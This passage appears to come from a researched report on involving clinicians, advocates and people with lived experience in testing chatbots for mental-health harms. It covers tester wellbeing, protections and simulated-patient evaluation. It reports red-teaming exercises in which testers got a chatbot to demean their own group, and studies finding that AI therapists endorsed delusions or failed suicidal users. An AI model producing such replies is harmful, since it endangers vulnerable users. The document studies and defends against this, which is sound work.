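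The arrangement would be easy to extend. A resident team could read complaints from users in crisis, see which clinicians had objected to a release, and check whether the company had followed their advice. The team would need people who can recognise a bad reply to someone with psychosis, and stricter privacy rules than a study of training runs requires.

### Confidentiality and testing from outside

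Without terms like METR's, experts who work for a developer may be unable to reveal that it ignored them. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees who red-team their own company's models may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching a non-disclosure agreement. They add that companies have often rewarded outside experts with credit for using the model, job opportunities or prestige. An expert who hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay quiet even if no contract requires it.

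NICE also uses confidentiality agreements, mainly to protect prices and unpublished trial data, but these do less harm because so much else is public. A patient organisation may not be able to disclose a drug's price, but anyone can read its submission and compare it with the committee's reasons. If an AI tester's confidentiality agreement covered only dangerous prompts and users' private conversations, the tester could still report what kind of failure they found, whether the developer fixed it, and whether the developer released the model anyway.

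People can also test a released chatbot without asking the company. In October 2026 the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI could not edit that verdict. But the testers could begin only once teenagers could already use the product, and they had no access to the company's own data on how the product was performing.

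Independent testing also carries legal risks. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that independent researchers lack legal protection and that many therefore keep quiet about the flaws they find. Others report a flaw to only one of the several developers it affects. Longpre and Appel, whose examples of harm include bad mental health advice, want developers to pay for useful reports and promise not to punish good-faith research. They also propose a central office to pass each report to every company affected. A charity that found several chatbots giving dangerous advice about fasting would then need to report it only once. The office could not force the companies to act, but they would find it harder to deny that they knew about the problem.

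### Industry money in patient groups

HTA has its own problem with independence, because many of the patient organisations that give evidence to the committee are not separate from the manufacturer, even if the committee is. Mandeville, Barker and colleagues examined this in *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment at England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence* (BMJ, 2019). They searched for payments to 53 patient organisations that had contributed to NICE appraisals in 2015 and 2016, counting those from the maker of the drug under review or of a competing product in the same year or the year before.

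Of the 53 organisations, 38 had taken such money. The organisations contributed to appraisals 117 times, and in 92 of those (79 per cent) they had a financial interest of this kind. NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 separate interests. Most of the other 114 went undisclosed because of NICE's own rules, which did not require the organisation to disclose the payment in 71 cases.

The study shows how common the funding was but not what effect it had. Patient groups might welcome a new drug whoever funds them, and the Canadian research described earlier found almost universal support among funded and unfunded groups alike. Companies may also give to groups that already agree with them. In that case, the money doesn't change any group's opinion, but groups that favour new drugs can afford staff to write submissions while more sceptical ones cannot, and disclosure does not correct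 this imbalance.

NICE's rules are stricter now. On its submission form, NICE asks every patient organisation for the amount and purpose of such payments, but only for the past 12 months. A large grant made 18 months before an appraisal could still have paid for the staff who wrote the submission. NICE also relies on organisations to report their own income.

AI developers could easily reproduce this problem. Charities that advise on self-harm or disability have small budgets, and AI companies have money to give. A developer could fund one, invite it to review a model and then cite its approval, without breaking any rule like NICE's. Transluce avoided part of this problem by refusing payment for its pilot at OpenAI. But a mental health charity with four employees probably cannot give a wealthy company six weeks of free work, and people with lived experience should not have to. Payment from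 a common fund, or at least a published record of who paid whom, would suit them better.

### Advice without power

Critics call this kind of participation tokenism. A company that appoints respected experts gains some of their credibility whether or not it follows their advice. OpenAI created its council amid growing criticism of ChatGPT's effect on young people, and could point to its members from the first day, before the council had changed anything. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder. Gillespie and colleagues see a similar danger in red-teaming, which companies present as proof of responsibility while the public learns little about how they do it. They are particularly wary of asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation, because the exchange can easily become "transactional". A person who describes a suicide attempt to a product team reveals something private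 and may never hear whether it made a difference.

The counterargument is that insiders can act sooner. OpenAI's council heard about the adult mode months before its planned launch, and its members could comment on drafts of messages to parents. Common Sense Media could not have done either. HTA is slower, and a NICE committee judges a finished drug that it cannot improve. Developers change their models every few weeks. If each update had to wait for a public committee, safer replies to suicidal users would also be delayed.

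This is a good argument for having advisers inside a company, but a weak one for leaving them without any power. Their speed depends on whether the company wants to listen, as OpenAI did on parental controls. The council's early warning about the adult mode gave OpenAI time to reconsider, but the company spent the next two months preparing to launch it. Publishing a unanimous objection and its own reply would not slow a developer down much, and a rule requiring this could apply only to major new features, not routine fixes.

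Outsiders can learn a lot about whether a company takes expert advice seriously from how it responds to advice it doesn't want. They can't see this if the company reports only the suggestions it adopted. The experts could help by agreeing in advance when they would speak out or resign, though each expert can resign only once, and the company then no longer has the person who objected as an adviser.

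### What the law requires

Some HTA bodies are legally required to involve patients. German law gives patient organisations seats at the Federal Joint Committee, and EU law requires assessors to hear from patients and clinical experts. Recent AI laws have moved towards disclosure and safety procedures, but they specify much less about who takes part.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing these harms. It covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm, publish it, and refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. The law does not require them to consult clinicians or people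 who have been suicidal, or to let outsiders test the chatbot. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help.

A second Californian law, Senate Bill 53, does require the largest developers to say how far they used third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But the law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks, so it would not cover separate suicides, however many there were.

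The EU's AI Act has required adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, but developers may do it themselves. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act calls for independent evaluators in many cases. It focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, so a regulator could argue that it covers widespread harm to people with mental illness. In the United States, AI companies have also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not a statute. Anthropic cites the accord as one reason for its agreement with METR.

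Lawsuits may give advisers more leverage than any of these rules. Senate Bill 243 lets people sue if a violation injures them, and OpenAI has told investors that the existing cases over users' deaths are among the main risks to its business. A company that launched a feature against the unanimous advice of its own experts would struggle to persuade a court that the harm was unforeseeable. But the risk of being sued also gives its lawyers a reason to keep such advice out of writing, or to avoid asking for it.

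## What does testing for harmful content do to the testers?

Eliciting harmful replies from a chatbot can distress testers within an hour, especially when the replies are about people like them. Researchers know much less about how often the distress lasts, because they have studied few red-teamers and mostly questioned them only once. Most evidence on longer-term effects comes from content moderators, who review what other people post online and often work under worse conditions than a psychiatrist or charity worker who advises an AI company.

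### Twenty Korean testers

The most direct evidence is in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, a 2026 study led by researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and people who attended them face prejudice from employers and potential marriage partners. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, demean people like them.

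Many participants drew on discrimination they had experienced. One tutor based an attempt on how parents talk about tutors from regional universities. The group made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Participants filled in questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
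| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge them by their university) | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how they valued their group and their place in it) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. It mainly reflects how consistently people changed, so a large effect size does not mean that anyone became severely distressed. If the changes followed a normal curve, about 17 of the 20 participants became more distressed and about 14 lost some collective self-esteem.

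The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain result (p = 0.049) and would not be significant after the usual correction for testing six measures. The drop was mostly in how participants thought others saw their group and in their sense of their own worth as members of it. Their private opinion of the group did not change significantly.

Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults without contesting them. Two felt hurt and tense and feared their futures might not turn out well. Others felt drained or ashamed.

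Although they had asked for the insults themselves, some participants found them hard to dismiss because they came from an AI. They knew that the model had learned from a huge amount of text and took its replies as what other people privately thought, rather than as the opinion of one rude stranger. One said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me".

Testers felt both proud and hurt when they got the chatbot to insult their group. They sometimes felt relieved when it refused, because it seemed to be defending the group. But one participant, whose attempts all failed, had kept drawing on painful experiences to try to make the chatbot call them inferior, and felt ashamed of having tried.

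Most participants nevertheless viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short. Many said they had stopped being passive users of AI and could now help to protect others, particularly people from their own group. The researchers regard this as a form of empowerment, but their evidence comes from interviews they conducted themselves, and participants may have wanted to please them. The questionnaire showed no rise in positive emotions, although people can find a task worthwhile without enjoying it.

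### What the Korean study leaves open

The researchers worked with a counselling psychologist to protect participants. They warned applicants about the offensive material and screened them for symptoms of trauma. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, they turned away seven who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep, and gave them information about counselling. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one finished ten minutes early. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress.

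After the task, participants had a break of at least five minutes with a guided breathing exercise, which the paper calls optional in one place and mandatory in another. The session ended with an interview and a debriefing, in which the researchers explained that discomfort was a natural response and told participants about free counselling. Participants completed the second questionnaire before the break, so their scores cannot show whether the break or debriefing helped.

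The KAIST researchers report that nobody told them of sustained distress, which is only mildly reassuring. Gillespie and colleagues discuss a similar claim about a public red-teaming event at a 2023 hacking conference, which organisers considered safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. But people may avoid counselling because of stigma or because they do not realise they need it.

Without a control group, the researchers could not separate the effect of insults about participants' own group from the effects of offensive material in general or of hard work. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating had larger rises in negative emotions. The researchers did not follow up weeks later to see whether participants had recovered. Screening removed the people most at risk, so the task may have looked safer than it would be for the public.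 But the researchers also asked applicants to describe earlier distress about the stereotype, so participants may have been more sensitive to it than most graduates of regional universities.

### Helping to produce the harm

A red-teamer has to imagine cruel content, ask a model for it, and treat it as a success when the model produces it, whereas a content moderator sees posts that other people wrote. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call the red-teamer's work "interactional labor". They describe a tester who plays a malicious person, anticipates what harm the model could do, documents the result and starts again. They argue that this carries risks beyond those of viewing harmful content, above all moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's values.

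Some of their evidence is rather remote from chatbots. They cite research in which American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans with similar exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety. But these people had killed, whereas a red-teamer knows that the conversation hurts nobody.

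A closer comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman playing the learner. They showed bodily signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, as most chatbots do. This suggests that knowing a scene is artificial does not fully protect people from stress, but stress during an experiment is weak evidence of lasting effects, such as nightmares a month later.

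The role a tester plays probably matters too. A psychiatrist who plays an innocent user, such as someone with an eating disorder, has little reason to feel guilty. A tester who has recovered from an eating disorder may be playing an earlier version of themselves, which could revive old thoughts. The Korean participants faced both problems, because they often spoke as people who despised their group and were also the targets of the model's replies. One also felt guilty about passing off other people's experiences as their own.

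Red-teaming still involves people when a language model writes the attacks. Feffer and colleagues used only language models as attackers, but they still had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results. They warn that reviewers of automated attacks face much the same exposure as people who attack by hand. Reviewers don't have to invent the scenarios, though, which should help if inventing them is what causes guilt.

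### People who do this work for a living

Paid red-teamers have described moral injury in interviews. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI, and interviews with 22. One red-teamer had read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used in them, then brought it back to the team. The researchers found that people could feel worse about themselves as they got better at making a model produce harmful output. Another red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it meant "I didn't come up with this", which fits the idea that writing the prompts oneself is part of the burden.

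Some people also reported intrusive thoughts, disturbed sleep and constant alertness to danger, and some could no longer watch programmes that involved violence or crimes against children. Pendse and colleagues cite these symptoms as evidence of the risk to red-teamers, but on average the people surveyed rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts (2.6 on a seven-point scale of frequency) and rated their sleep between fair and good. People who worked with content for longer stretches each day tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43). That could be because of the content, the long hours or something else about those jobs.

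Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red-teaming, and four of them did only that, so the survey provides little evidence about red-teamers in particular. The nine spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, and 1.5 hours a day without a break, compared with 30 to 40 hours a week for most respondents overall. All respondents had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it.

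An older and more positive result comes from Anthropic's early project with crowdworkers, described in its 2022 paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The company consulted specialists in online safety when designing the task and measured the workers' well-being. According to Pendse and colleagues, the workers felt positively about the work. Crowdworkers who dislike a task can often leave it for another, so those who did the most may have been the least bothered by it. The project also asked for bad behaviour of any kind, and making a chatbot swear is a different experience from making it describe child abuse.

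The burden may also fall unevenly within a team. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China and identified the marginalisation of vulnerable red-teamers as one of the main problems. They also cite earlier research which found that women and minority staff did a disproportionate share of the ethical work at AI companies, and that their managers often overlooked this work. A red-teamer in the AURA study wanted diverse teams but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group could have a long-term effect.

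### Content moderators

Many more researchers have studied moderators than testers, but their results vary widely depending on whom they asked and how. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that there is still little agreement on what such studies should measure.

Three surveys used the same ten questions about general distress. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, which may have attracted people the job had harmed. To check the results, Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at one company, where about 80 per cent of the moderators replied. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed African moderators,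 most of whom had worked for contractors to Meta or TikTok. In a fourth project, *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) added measures of PTSD and depression and, for a small American group, interviews by trained clinical assessors.

| Survey | Moderators | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188, recruited online | 35% had moderate to severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 at one company | 24% had moderate to severe distress |
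| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 in Africa | 55% had distress above a stricter cutoff |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international group | 166, contacted through contractors in Asia and Latin America | 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD and 49% for depression |
| Gauthier and colleagues, American group | 19 | 26% had probable PTSD by questionnaire, 5% by interview |

Pendse and colleagues write that 93.1 per cent of moderators in the first survey had moderate to severe distress, but the original paper gives 34.6 per cent. The higher figure includes everyone outside the healthy range, even people with slight symptoms.

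The African moderators had an average distress score of 21.9, compared with 10.7 for those at Spence and DeMarco's company. The percentages in the table understate this gap because Abdelkadir and colleagues did not count moderate distress. The content is unlikely to be the only cause. Moderators told the researchers about misleading job advertisements, low pay, and work permits that employers had let expire, which left people afraid of the police and unable to visit their families. Confidentiality agreements stopped moderators from talking about their work.

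Former TikTok moderators in Africa scored higher for distress than current ones, at 21.1 compared with 17.2. The work may have caused lasting damage, but the most distressed moderators may also have been the most likely to leave. Unemployment probably contributed, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not.

In the first two surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than monthly. But in the first, this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and daily hours of exposure, but most of their moderators spent about four hours or less a day on such material, so there was little variation.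 Exposure and working conditions both seem to matter, but surveys taken at one moment cannot show how much each contributes.

### Symptoms and diagnoses

In the American study, five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Exhaustion or trouble elsewhere in a person's life can raise a questionnaire score, and an interviewer can ask about these. Reports that a quarter of moderators have PTSD therefore probably overstate how many would be diagnosed.

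Gauthier and colleagues also compared the moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers. The two groups did not differ significantly on the PTSD questionnaire. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, but this comparison is partly circular because they rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma, and repeated exposure to horrific material at work can count as one. All 19 moderators qualified, compared with one of the 26 others. The interview results on mood are more informative. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and none of the comparison group did. However, the difference is only three people, and 11 of the moderators had a history of major depression, some of which may have begun before they took the job.

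The strongest evidence that moderators can do this work without their mental health steadily worsening comes from their employer, the outsourcing company TaskUs. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 TaskUs moderators, all of whom had access to the company's resilience programme. Their secondary traumatic stress, meaning distress from other people's trauma, averaged 21.1 in their first three months and 21.2 after about a year, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

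The researchers worked for TaskUs, which also screens applicants for their ability to cope. Only 131 people were measured a third time, and they had started out slightly less stressed than the group as a whole. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the programme protected the moderators or they would have coped anyway. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that this work inevitably traumatises people. At Spence and DeMarco's company, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

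### Research on trauma and suicide

People who have lived through trauma usually cope well when researchers ask them about it. *Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies with more than 70,000 participants. Questions about trauma caused some immediate but not extreme distress, and participants generally found taking part positive and did not regret it. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) similarly found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly on average after exposure to questions and other material about suicide.

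These findings are a good reason not to exclude people from AI testing simply because they have a painful history. Professionals who assume former patients are too fragile may be protecting them from something most could manage, and losing the knowledge those patients would bring. But answering questions about a suicide attempt differs from trying to make a chatbot encourage one. A research interviewer tries not to upset the participant, while a red-teamer tries to get the worst reply possible, perhaps dozens of times.

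Patients who advise health technology assessment bodies are closer to AI testers in purpose, since they use their experience to judge a product. Most of NICE's patient experts rate their involvement highly, though the discussion of cost distressed some bereaved participants. Nobody asks patient experts to argue that people with the condition are worthless, whereas the Korean participants had to get a chatbot to argue roughly that.

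### Clinicians, advocates and people with lived experience

Clinicians who rate chatbot replies do much the same task as moderators, but usually far less of it. Together, the psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed some 1,800 replies for OpenAI handled about as many items as one moderator may face in two shifts, according to Spence and colleagues. These clinicians were also used to hearing about suicidal thoughts and had careers they could return to. The risk to a clinician who spends a few hours on ratings is therefore probably lower than the moderator surveys suggest, though the surveys may be a better guide for a clinician who does the work every week. Playing the attacker could trouble clinicians in a different way, because they have to try to bring about the outcome they have trained to prevent.

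Advocates are harder to classify, because a charity worker who speaks for people with eating disorders may never have had one or may have nearly died of one. Some already hear distressing accounts every day, and testing adds to that strain. They may also worry about using members' stories to provoke harmful responses from an AI, just as the Korean participant worried about borrowing other people's experiences.

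The Korean study is the closest match to testing by people with lived experience, since the harmful replies were about the testers themselves. But a stereotype about universities is a much milder subject than suicide or psychosis. A reply that encourages self-harm could endanger a tester who still has such urges, and a tester who once had delusions might find a persuasive chatbot harder to doubt than other people would. The Korean screening rule could also exclude many of the people whose experience is most relevant, because disturbed sleep and constant alertness are common after a crisis.

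Testing companies are also likely to use the same people repeatedly. If a developer knows only a few testers who have recovered from psychosis, it may ask them back for every new model, and studying the effects of a single 45-minute session reveals little about the effects of a tenth. A study that followed such testers for six months, alongside similar people who tested the same models for unrelated faults, would be more informative than another survey of moderators.

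## How can testers be protected without losing what they know?

Developers are already recruiting testers and cannot wait for a six-month study of how repeated sessions affect those testers. Most of the available protections come from other kinds of work, and researchers have rarely compared testers who had a given protection with testers who did not. The surest way to reduce the harm is probably to show people less of the harmful material, by asking experts to do only what no program can do.

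### Where the protections come from

Pendse and colleagues looked for jobs that resemble each part of a red-teamer's work. Actors play unpleasant characters, therapists hear about suffering they can do little to prevent, conflict photographers document harm, and content moderators review harmful material all day. Each profession has its own ways of coping, many of which are based on practitioners' advice. Red-teaming projects have also adopted some standard rules for protecting research participants.

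| Protection | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent, the right to refuse, pay regardless of completion | Research ethics | In use with testers, effect on distress unknown |
| Screening | Research ethics, moderation companies | In use with testers, effect unknown |
| Session limits | Journalists | A small survey linked longer stretches of work to worse sleep |
| Rotation between subjects | Social workers | Untested on red-teamers |
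| Greyscale, blurring and muting | Content moderators | Studied with images and video, not chatbot conversations |
| Leaving the role and debriefing | Actors | Practitioners' advice and individual cases |
| Talking to colleagues | Content moderators | Linked to lower distress in a survey |
| Counselling | Content moderators | Use not linked to lower distress in the same survey |
| Later follow-up | Long-term research on moderators | One company's moderators, with no comparison group |

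### Before a session

People cannot properly consent to seeing material they cannot picture. Training for journalists goes further than the standard warning that content may be distressing. Pendse and colleagues cite advice to talk beforehand with someone who has handled similar material, ask what it was like to see and which parts affected them most, and then imagine coping well with it. A developer could arrange an hour with a former tester at little cost, provided its confidentiality agreement allows that person to discuss the work.

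Consent also means less if testers lose money by leaving. In the image-testing project in Ghana, Nigeria and India, Rastogi and colleagues let students drop out at any time without consequence, but each university decided how to pay them. The two in India paid a fixed amount and set weekly quotas, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid for each prompt. A student paid by the prompt who stops after an upsetting image earns less.

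The project's figures do not show that people do less work for a fixed fee. Students at the two Indian sites averaged about 54 and 57 submissions each, compared with 81 in Ghana and 28 in Nigeria. The quotas probably helped, and the sites differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pay. Still, it seems safe to follow the Korean researchers, who paid participants in full even if they stopped early.

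A tester should also be able to refuse a category of harm without giving a reason, because an explanation might reveal something private. A psychiatrist may be willing to test replies about psychosis but not about child abuse. This can make coverage uneven, since many testers may refuse the same disturbing subjects. A developer that records the refusals will at least know where it has little evidence and needs another method.

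### During a session

Some journalists who work with violent footage treat exposure like a dose of radiation, monitoring it so that they can stop in time. The comparison is useful, but nobody knows how much exposure to harmful chatbot replies is safe. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. A limit of 60 to 90 minutes seems sensible, but it wouldn't guarantee testers' safety, because the Korean participants became distressed within 45 minutes.

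Testers can also miss failures when sessions are short. Chatbots tend to do worse in long conversations, so a tester who must stop after an hour may never see the failure. Saving the conversation and resuming it another day solves this, but the tester then has to get back into the role.

Researchers who studied social workers recommend giving each of them a variety of cases to guard against the emotional exhaustion known as compassion fatigue. A general red team can easily rotate testers between subjects in the same way. Changing subjects makes less sense for a tester recruited because they have recovered from anorexia, since what they know about the illness is of little use in testing for racism. That person could instead alternate between tasks, trying to provoke harmful replies one week and helping to write good ones the next.

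Zhang and colleagues list several ways to weaken the impact of images and video, including greyscale, blurring, hiding faces, muting sound and playing Tetris immediately afterwards. Moderators have told researchers that sound makes a video much harder to bear. But altering the material may remove the detail that a tester is there to notice. Blurring could easily have hidden the left-handed wave that a Ghanaian student recognised as rude. It would be better to show a blurred image first and let the tester reveal parts of it.

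These tools do little to protect testers from text, which they have to read to judge. Testers of voice chatbots can read a transcript instead of listening, but they will then miss a sneering or seductive tone.

### Leaving the role

Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer so that medical trainees could practise. Some began to have similar symptoms in their own lives. These accounts don't show how often this happens, but the actors' work closely resembles that of a tester who spends an hour writing to a chatbot as a suicidal person.

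Actors use two techniques to separate themselves from a part. "De-roling" means doing something that reminds them who they are without the character, and debriefing means discussing with others how the part felt. An actor might imagine the character as a separate person whose words and habits they have borrowed. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers use a separate username or computer profile for testing, and a different chat application from the one they use for ordinary work.

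These habits take almost no effort or money, so a developer can suggest them without waiting for a trial. But they assume the tester is playing an invented character. A tester who draws on their own suicide attempt has no such character to leave behind, and might do better to write what a friend in that situation would say, or let a program play the user.

Organisers sometimes use "debriefing" to mean only telling people the results. Bentley and colleagues debriefed the six clinicians who rated simulated conversations about suicide in this way. The clinicians could also use their employer's normal mental health support. Learning the results may itself help protect testers. Moderators in one study felt most positive about their work when they heard it had helped save a child, but they rarely got such news. Pendse and colleagues recommend telling red-teamers which safety features came from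 their findings.

### Counselling and follow-up

Pendse and colleagues report survey evidence that moderators who talked to coworkers or had mental health services available were less distressed, but those who used the services were not. This is weak evidence against counselling, because the most distressed people have the most reason to seek it.

Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared that their employer would find out what they said, and others because they feared that their descriptions would traumatise the counsellor. One contractor had no suitable insurance and had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. A developer should therefore pay for a counsellor who is independent of the company and used to such material, and should make the counselling available to contractors and volunteers too.

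Rastogi and colleagues budgeted for a counsellor at the site in Punjab, and about 39 per cent of the students there used the service. The researchers take this as a sign of how much testers need support. The uptake may also reflect how easy the counsellor was to reach, since nobody at the 2023 hacking conference used the therapists on call.

Outside experts often work alone, so it is harder to arrange for them to talk to colleagues. Pendse and colleagues propose paying current and former red-teamers to support others. They also think that nondisclosure agreements covering a model's weaknesses may not cover a tester's feelings, so testers from different companies could meet to discuss how the work affects them. A developer could remove any doubt by stating in the contract that testers may have these discussions.

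Follow-up could show whether these protections work. Conflict photographers watch for changes in their behaviour, emotions, physical health and faith in the purpose of their work, such as drinking more or feeling sick. Testers could write down their usual reactions to stress before starting, and someone could ask about those reactions again a week and a month later. An independent clinician should keep the answers, because a company should not hold health records on people who criticise its products. Follow-up should get more of the budget than additional untested relaxation exercises.

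### Whom to screen out

A developer that wants to find chatbot replies that encourage eating disorders has good reason to recruit people who have had one. They are the people most likely to notice that praise for a user's discipline is dangerous, and the company would lose that knowledge if it turned them all away. But some of them still have urges that such replies could revive, so accepting them all would put testers at risk, mostly for the benefit of the company and its users.

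Screening testers for current symptoms, as the Korean researchers did, is better than screening by diagnosis, because people's vulnerability changes. But someone can sleep badly and still be well enough to rate a few replies, and an applicant who needs the fee may hide their symptoms.

The dilemma is less severe if the developer screens people for particular tasks, because some testing tasks expose people to much more harmful material than others. Someone who was recently in crisis could explain which situations a test should cover without seeing any harmful replies. Someone who has been well for years might read selected replies. Far fewer people need to spend an hour trying to make a chatbot encourage starvation.

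VERA-MH, a suicide-risk test, is a partial example. Its developers asked people with experience of mental illness or suicidal thoughts to comment on the scoring guide through surveys and meetings, so none of these people had to play a suicidal user. However, people may not think of a harm until they see it. For example, someone who would object to a compliment about self-control might never have suggested testing for one.

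Some people at risk will still need to see harmful replies. Before asking them to do this, a developer should be able to state what it hopes to learn from them that it couldn't learn from clinicians, advocates or programs. Finding an unfamiliar kind of harm can meet that standard, but counting how often a known harm occurs usually cannot.

### An exposure budget

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous replies to suicidal users, and testers find none in 3,000 conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is:

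(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below this value of p if the conversations are a random sample of the ones it cares about and the testers recognise every failure.

At two minutes each, the 3,000 conversations take 100 hours to read, or 67 sessions of 90 minutes or 100 sessions of an hour. One person doing one session a week would need between 15 months and nearly two years, and the company would have replaced the model long before then. Ten people could finish in seven to ten sessions each, or twice as many sessions if two people had to read every conversation.

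Two minutes is also an optimistic estimate. Bentley and colleagues capped their conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to limit the clinicians' work. A 4,000-word conversation would take 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and 3,000 of them would take 800 hours.

A target of 0.1 per cent is not particularly demanding either. Roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. If each of them had one such conversation, a 0.1 per cent rate would mean 1,350 dangerous conversations every week. Confirming a rate below 0.01 per cent would take ten times as much reading.

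Experts therefore cannot do most of the measuring. Their time is better spent choosing what to test, recognising new kinds of failure and deciding what counts as a good reply.

### Simulated patients

Developers can avoid much of this exposure by having a language model play the user. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) created 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder by combining five types of drinker, identified in a large American survey, with three stages of readiness to change.

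After every message from the chatbot, the simulated patient interprets it in light of its character's beliefs, then adjusts scores from 1 to 5 for ten psychological states, such as hopelessness and craving. It then records a reason for the change, picks a way of coping and writes a reply. For example, a patient who believes they are beyond help might see advice to stop drinking completely as an impossible demand, which raises their hopelessness from 4 to 5. Between weekly sessions, a model writes a journal of the patient's week and decides whether they relapsed, left therapy or attempted suicide.

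Across 369 sessions, the simulated patients talked to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. For comparison, some talked to a chatbot instructed to be cruel, and others read an information booklet. Without asking anyone to play a suicidal drinker, Steenstra and colleagues found that AI therapists sometimes endorsed patients' delusions or failed to calm suicidal patients.

They argue that human testers cannot detect harm that builds up over weeks, because testers are only playing a part and the conversations do not really change them. The experiences of actors and red-teamers suggest that playing a part can change people, though not in ways that predict what would happen to a patient. But the simulated suicide attempts have a similar weakness, since they are a language model's guesses about what a person would do.

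Steenstra and colleagues checked their simulated patients in two ways. First, they gave each one its character description and scores, then had it complete standard clinical questionnaires. The assigned hopelessness scores correlated almost perfectly with the questionnaire results (0.97). This shows that the model can follow its character description, but not that the character resembles a real person with a drinking problem.

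For the second check, six professionals and three graduate students with knowledge of addiction treatment read 30 of the first sessions. On average, they rated the simulated patients 3.77 out of 5 for realism and the journals and later events 4.27, but they were less sure that the patient could pass for a real one (3.47). One reviewer thought a patient sounded like someone in "a dramatic Disney movie", and another saw two AIs stuck arguing in metaphors. The reviewers judged whether the events were plausible, but nobody compared the events with what happened to real patients who used these chatbots.

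### Automated graders

VERA-MH uses one model to play users at different levels of suicide risk and another to grade the chatbot's replies. Clinicians, suicide-prevention experts and AI developers designed it together (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). They decided against asking people to play the users because that would raise ethical questions, be expensive and be difficult to do on a large scale.

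The current version has 100 fictional users. Clinicians decided what share of them would be at each level of risk. Language models helped write the users' biographies, and the clinicians checked them. A recommended run includes two conversations with each user and costs about $220 per chatbot, so a developer can afford to repeat the test for every update.

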